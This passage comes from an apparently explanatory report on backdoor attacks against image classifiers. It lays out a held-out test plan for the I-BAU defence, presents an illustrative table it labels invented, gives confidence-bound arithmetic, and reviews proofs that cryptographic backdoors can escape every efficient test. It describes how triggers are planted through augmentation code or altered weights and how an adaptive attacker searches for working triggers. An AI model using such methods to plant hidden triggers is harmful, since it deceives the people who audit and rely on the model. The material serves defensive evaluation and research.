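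The argument about pointless triggers is also weaker for rotations. A rotation changes nearly the whole picture, but an unpoisoned model doesn't assign every rotated picture to the attacker's chosen class. The attacker therefore has a reason to use a large rotation as a trigger, and a model might learn it from fewer pictures than it needs to learn the random pattern. The backdoor planted with only four rotated stop signs, or 0.01% of the training set, is some evidence for this. That result came from a different dataset and a narrower attack, so it doesn't refute the claim, but a defender worried about rotations should measure the resistance point for rotations separately.

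### A test plan for I-BAU

I-BAU, which trains a model to resist small input changes, is a good candidate for a held-out test. Its results on WaNet are encouraging, but none of the studies described here tested it on rotations.

The tester first sorts attacks by trigger form and insertion route.

| | Stored files | Augmentation code |
|---|---|---|
| Added patterns | Use for tuning: corner patch, transparent overlay | Use for tuning: the same patterns, added as pictures load |
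| Transformations | Hold out: saved rotations, blurs, colour changes and warps | Hold out: the same transformations, applied as pictures load |

If the whole bottom row is held out, the designers cannot tune I-BAU on a saved rotation and then present a loaded one as new. The two routes can still be compared within each row if the attacker alters the same share of pictures per epoch in both. Flareon belongs in the bottom right as a separate case, because it has ten target classes and warps 80% of the pictures.

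The test then proceeds as follows.

1. **Separate the teams.** One team tunes I-BAU and another chooses the held-out attacks. The second team might prepare five angles of rotation, five strengths of blur, five colour changes and five warps, making 20 attacks in augmentation code, and save one from each family to disk for the comparison between routes.
2. **Freeze the defence.** The first team tunes I-BAU on added patterns only. It fixes the learning rate, the limit on input changes, the number of repair rounds and the clean set of, say, 2,500 pictures, then hands over the code. Nobody changes anything after seeing a held-out result.
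3. **Train with several seeds.** The second team trains each attack with five seeds, using one recipe with a learning rate that falls normally. It also trains a never-poisoned twin for each seed.
4. **Repair every model the same way.** The repair pictures go through trusted loading code. A separate set of runs can use the malicious loader, to find out whether it plants the backdoor again.
5. **Replay nearby triggers.** The team tests each repaired model on the original trigger and on neighbouring angles, blurs, colours or warps, and does the same for the twin.
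6. **Apply a rule set in advance.** An attack might count as a failure for I-BAU if, in any seed, a nearby trigger works more than 10 points better than the twin's worst result. A repair that leaves clean accuracy below 85% also counts as a failure.

If all the attacks use the same training recipe, one twin per seed can serve all of them. When training a twin, the augmentation routine must still draw its usual random numbers, but with the probability of poisoning set to zero. The test then needs 125 models, made up of 20 × 5 for the augmentation attacks, 4 × 5 for the saved ones and five twins. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed eight to ten minutes to train a similar model for ten epochs, which suggests about an hour and a half for 100 epochs. All 125 would take roughly 190 hours on one graphics card, or a day on eight.

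Setting the probability to exactly zero matters because even ten poisoned pictures can push a twin over the limit. In one kind of twin that Xu, Xu and Zhu trained with that many, the attack succeeded 11–16% of the time, above their 5% limit, compared with 2–3% for models trained without the trigger. If the trigger is a rotation or heavy blur, even a truly clean twin might exceed 5%, and the tester should still keep it as the baseline for comparison.

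The report should show the worst case beside the mean. These invented results, in per cent, show why:

| Held-out family (25 models each) | Mean, original trigger | Worst model, original trigger | Worst model, any nearby trigger | Worst twin, any nearby trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 8 | 71 | 88 | 14 |
| Blur | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Colour change | 4 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Warp | 6 | 38 | 41 | 4 |

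The triggers worked about 5% of the time on average, which would look like a successful defence in a benchmark. But at least one rotation model and one warp model kept a backdoor that worked far more often than in any twin. Blur and colour changes passed, even though one colour trigger worked 12% of the time, because it worked nearly as often in the twins.

### What twenty passes prove

Suppose I-BAU passes on all 20 held-out attacks. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it fails on a share q of attacks like these, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 independent tests is (1 − q)²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

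q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If a defence passes all 20 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still almost 14%. With one failure in 20, the bound would be about 22%. To bring it below 5%, the tester would need 59 passes and no failures, and to bring it below 1%, 299 passes and no failures.

Only independent attacks count towards the bound. Training each of 20 attacks with five seeds gives 100 results but still only 20 attacks, and even those may not all be independent. If I-BAU either handles all rotations or none, the five angles amount to one test. With four families that each pass or fail as a block, the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, so it makes sense to add families before adding angles.

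The bound also depends on future attacks being drawn from the same pool as the tested sample, and an adaptive attacker ensures that they aren't. Suppose only 1% of possible triggers defeat I-BAU. A defender who faces a randomly chosen trigger is fairly safe, but an attacker who can test triggers privately needs only about 299 random attempts for a 95% chance of finding one that works. The same calculation gives the defender's figure of 299 tests. A more skilled attacker would search where the defence looks weak and need fewer attempts.

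### Can a defence work against every attack?

Three theoretical studies examine whether better testing could ever show that a defence works against unseen attacks. Each relies on assumptions about what the attacker and defender control, and none covers an ordinary image network trained with malicious augmentation code.

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can escape every efficient test. In their first construction, the attacker adds a hidden check to a finished model. The check reads part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent a file. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. With the secret key, the attacker can slightly alter any input to include a valid signature. A defender who can only submit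 inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Despite that proof, someone who inspects the model's internals could see the check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from them, but only in simple networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker draws those random weights from a slightly altered distribution and then trains honestly. Under another cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even with full access to the weights and training data.

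One reply is that augmentation code normally has less control than this attacker. It can alter pictures, but it can't insert a signature check or choose the starting weights unless it tampers with other parts of the program. Another is that a defender can repair every model, or add noise to every input, without first detecting a backdoor. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser and others with showing that such mitigation could be practical, but conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. The defender can also supply the random numbers and verify the training, which prevents the second construction from being planted.

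*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a backdoor in a dataset can be indistinguishable from a natural feature. For example, a dataset might contain 500 pictures of trucks with a yellow square in the corner. An attacker may have added the squares, or a haulage company may put yellow stickers on its trucks. If both explanations would produce the same files, no algorithm that sees only the files can tell which is true. The defender therefore needs a further assumption, such as that poisoned images are rare or form a separate cluster.

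Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one example with that feature changes the model's outputs on other examples that have it, and they build a detector with a guarantee that holds under this assumption. A rotation or Flareon's warps could well satisfy the assumption, but the AugMix attack might not.

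TrojAI's evaluators found that clean models also learn misleading shortcuts, which detectors often mistook for backdoors. This supports the general argument that planted features can look the same as natural ones. The argument applies much less to augmentation attacks when the defender has the original files, because comparing each picture before and after augmentation reveals which features the routine added. A defender who receives only the finished model cannot make this comparison.

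*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study when defence is possible at all. The trigger is a randomly chosen input. The attacker then changes the model's answer on that input, but may change its answers on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to decide which.

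With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. The defender takes a vote on the suspicious input among other models in the class that nearly agree with the one received. The vote should usually match the received model's answer if that model is clean, and usually differ from it if the input is a trigger. With limited computing power, defence is still possible for any class of models that a program can learn efficiently. It is not possible for general circuits of moderate size if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, exists.

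The positive result offers little reassurance in practice. It assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas an augmentation attacker chooses a rotation or warp because it works well. The condition on ε is also hard to meet, since the networks in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tests have 11 million weights and d is typically at least that large. The backdoor could therefore affect no more than about one ordinary input in ten million. The negative result shows that some circuits can hide a trigger from every efficient defender, but not that an attacker could steer ordinary training towards such a circuit by altering pictures.
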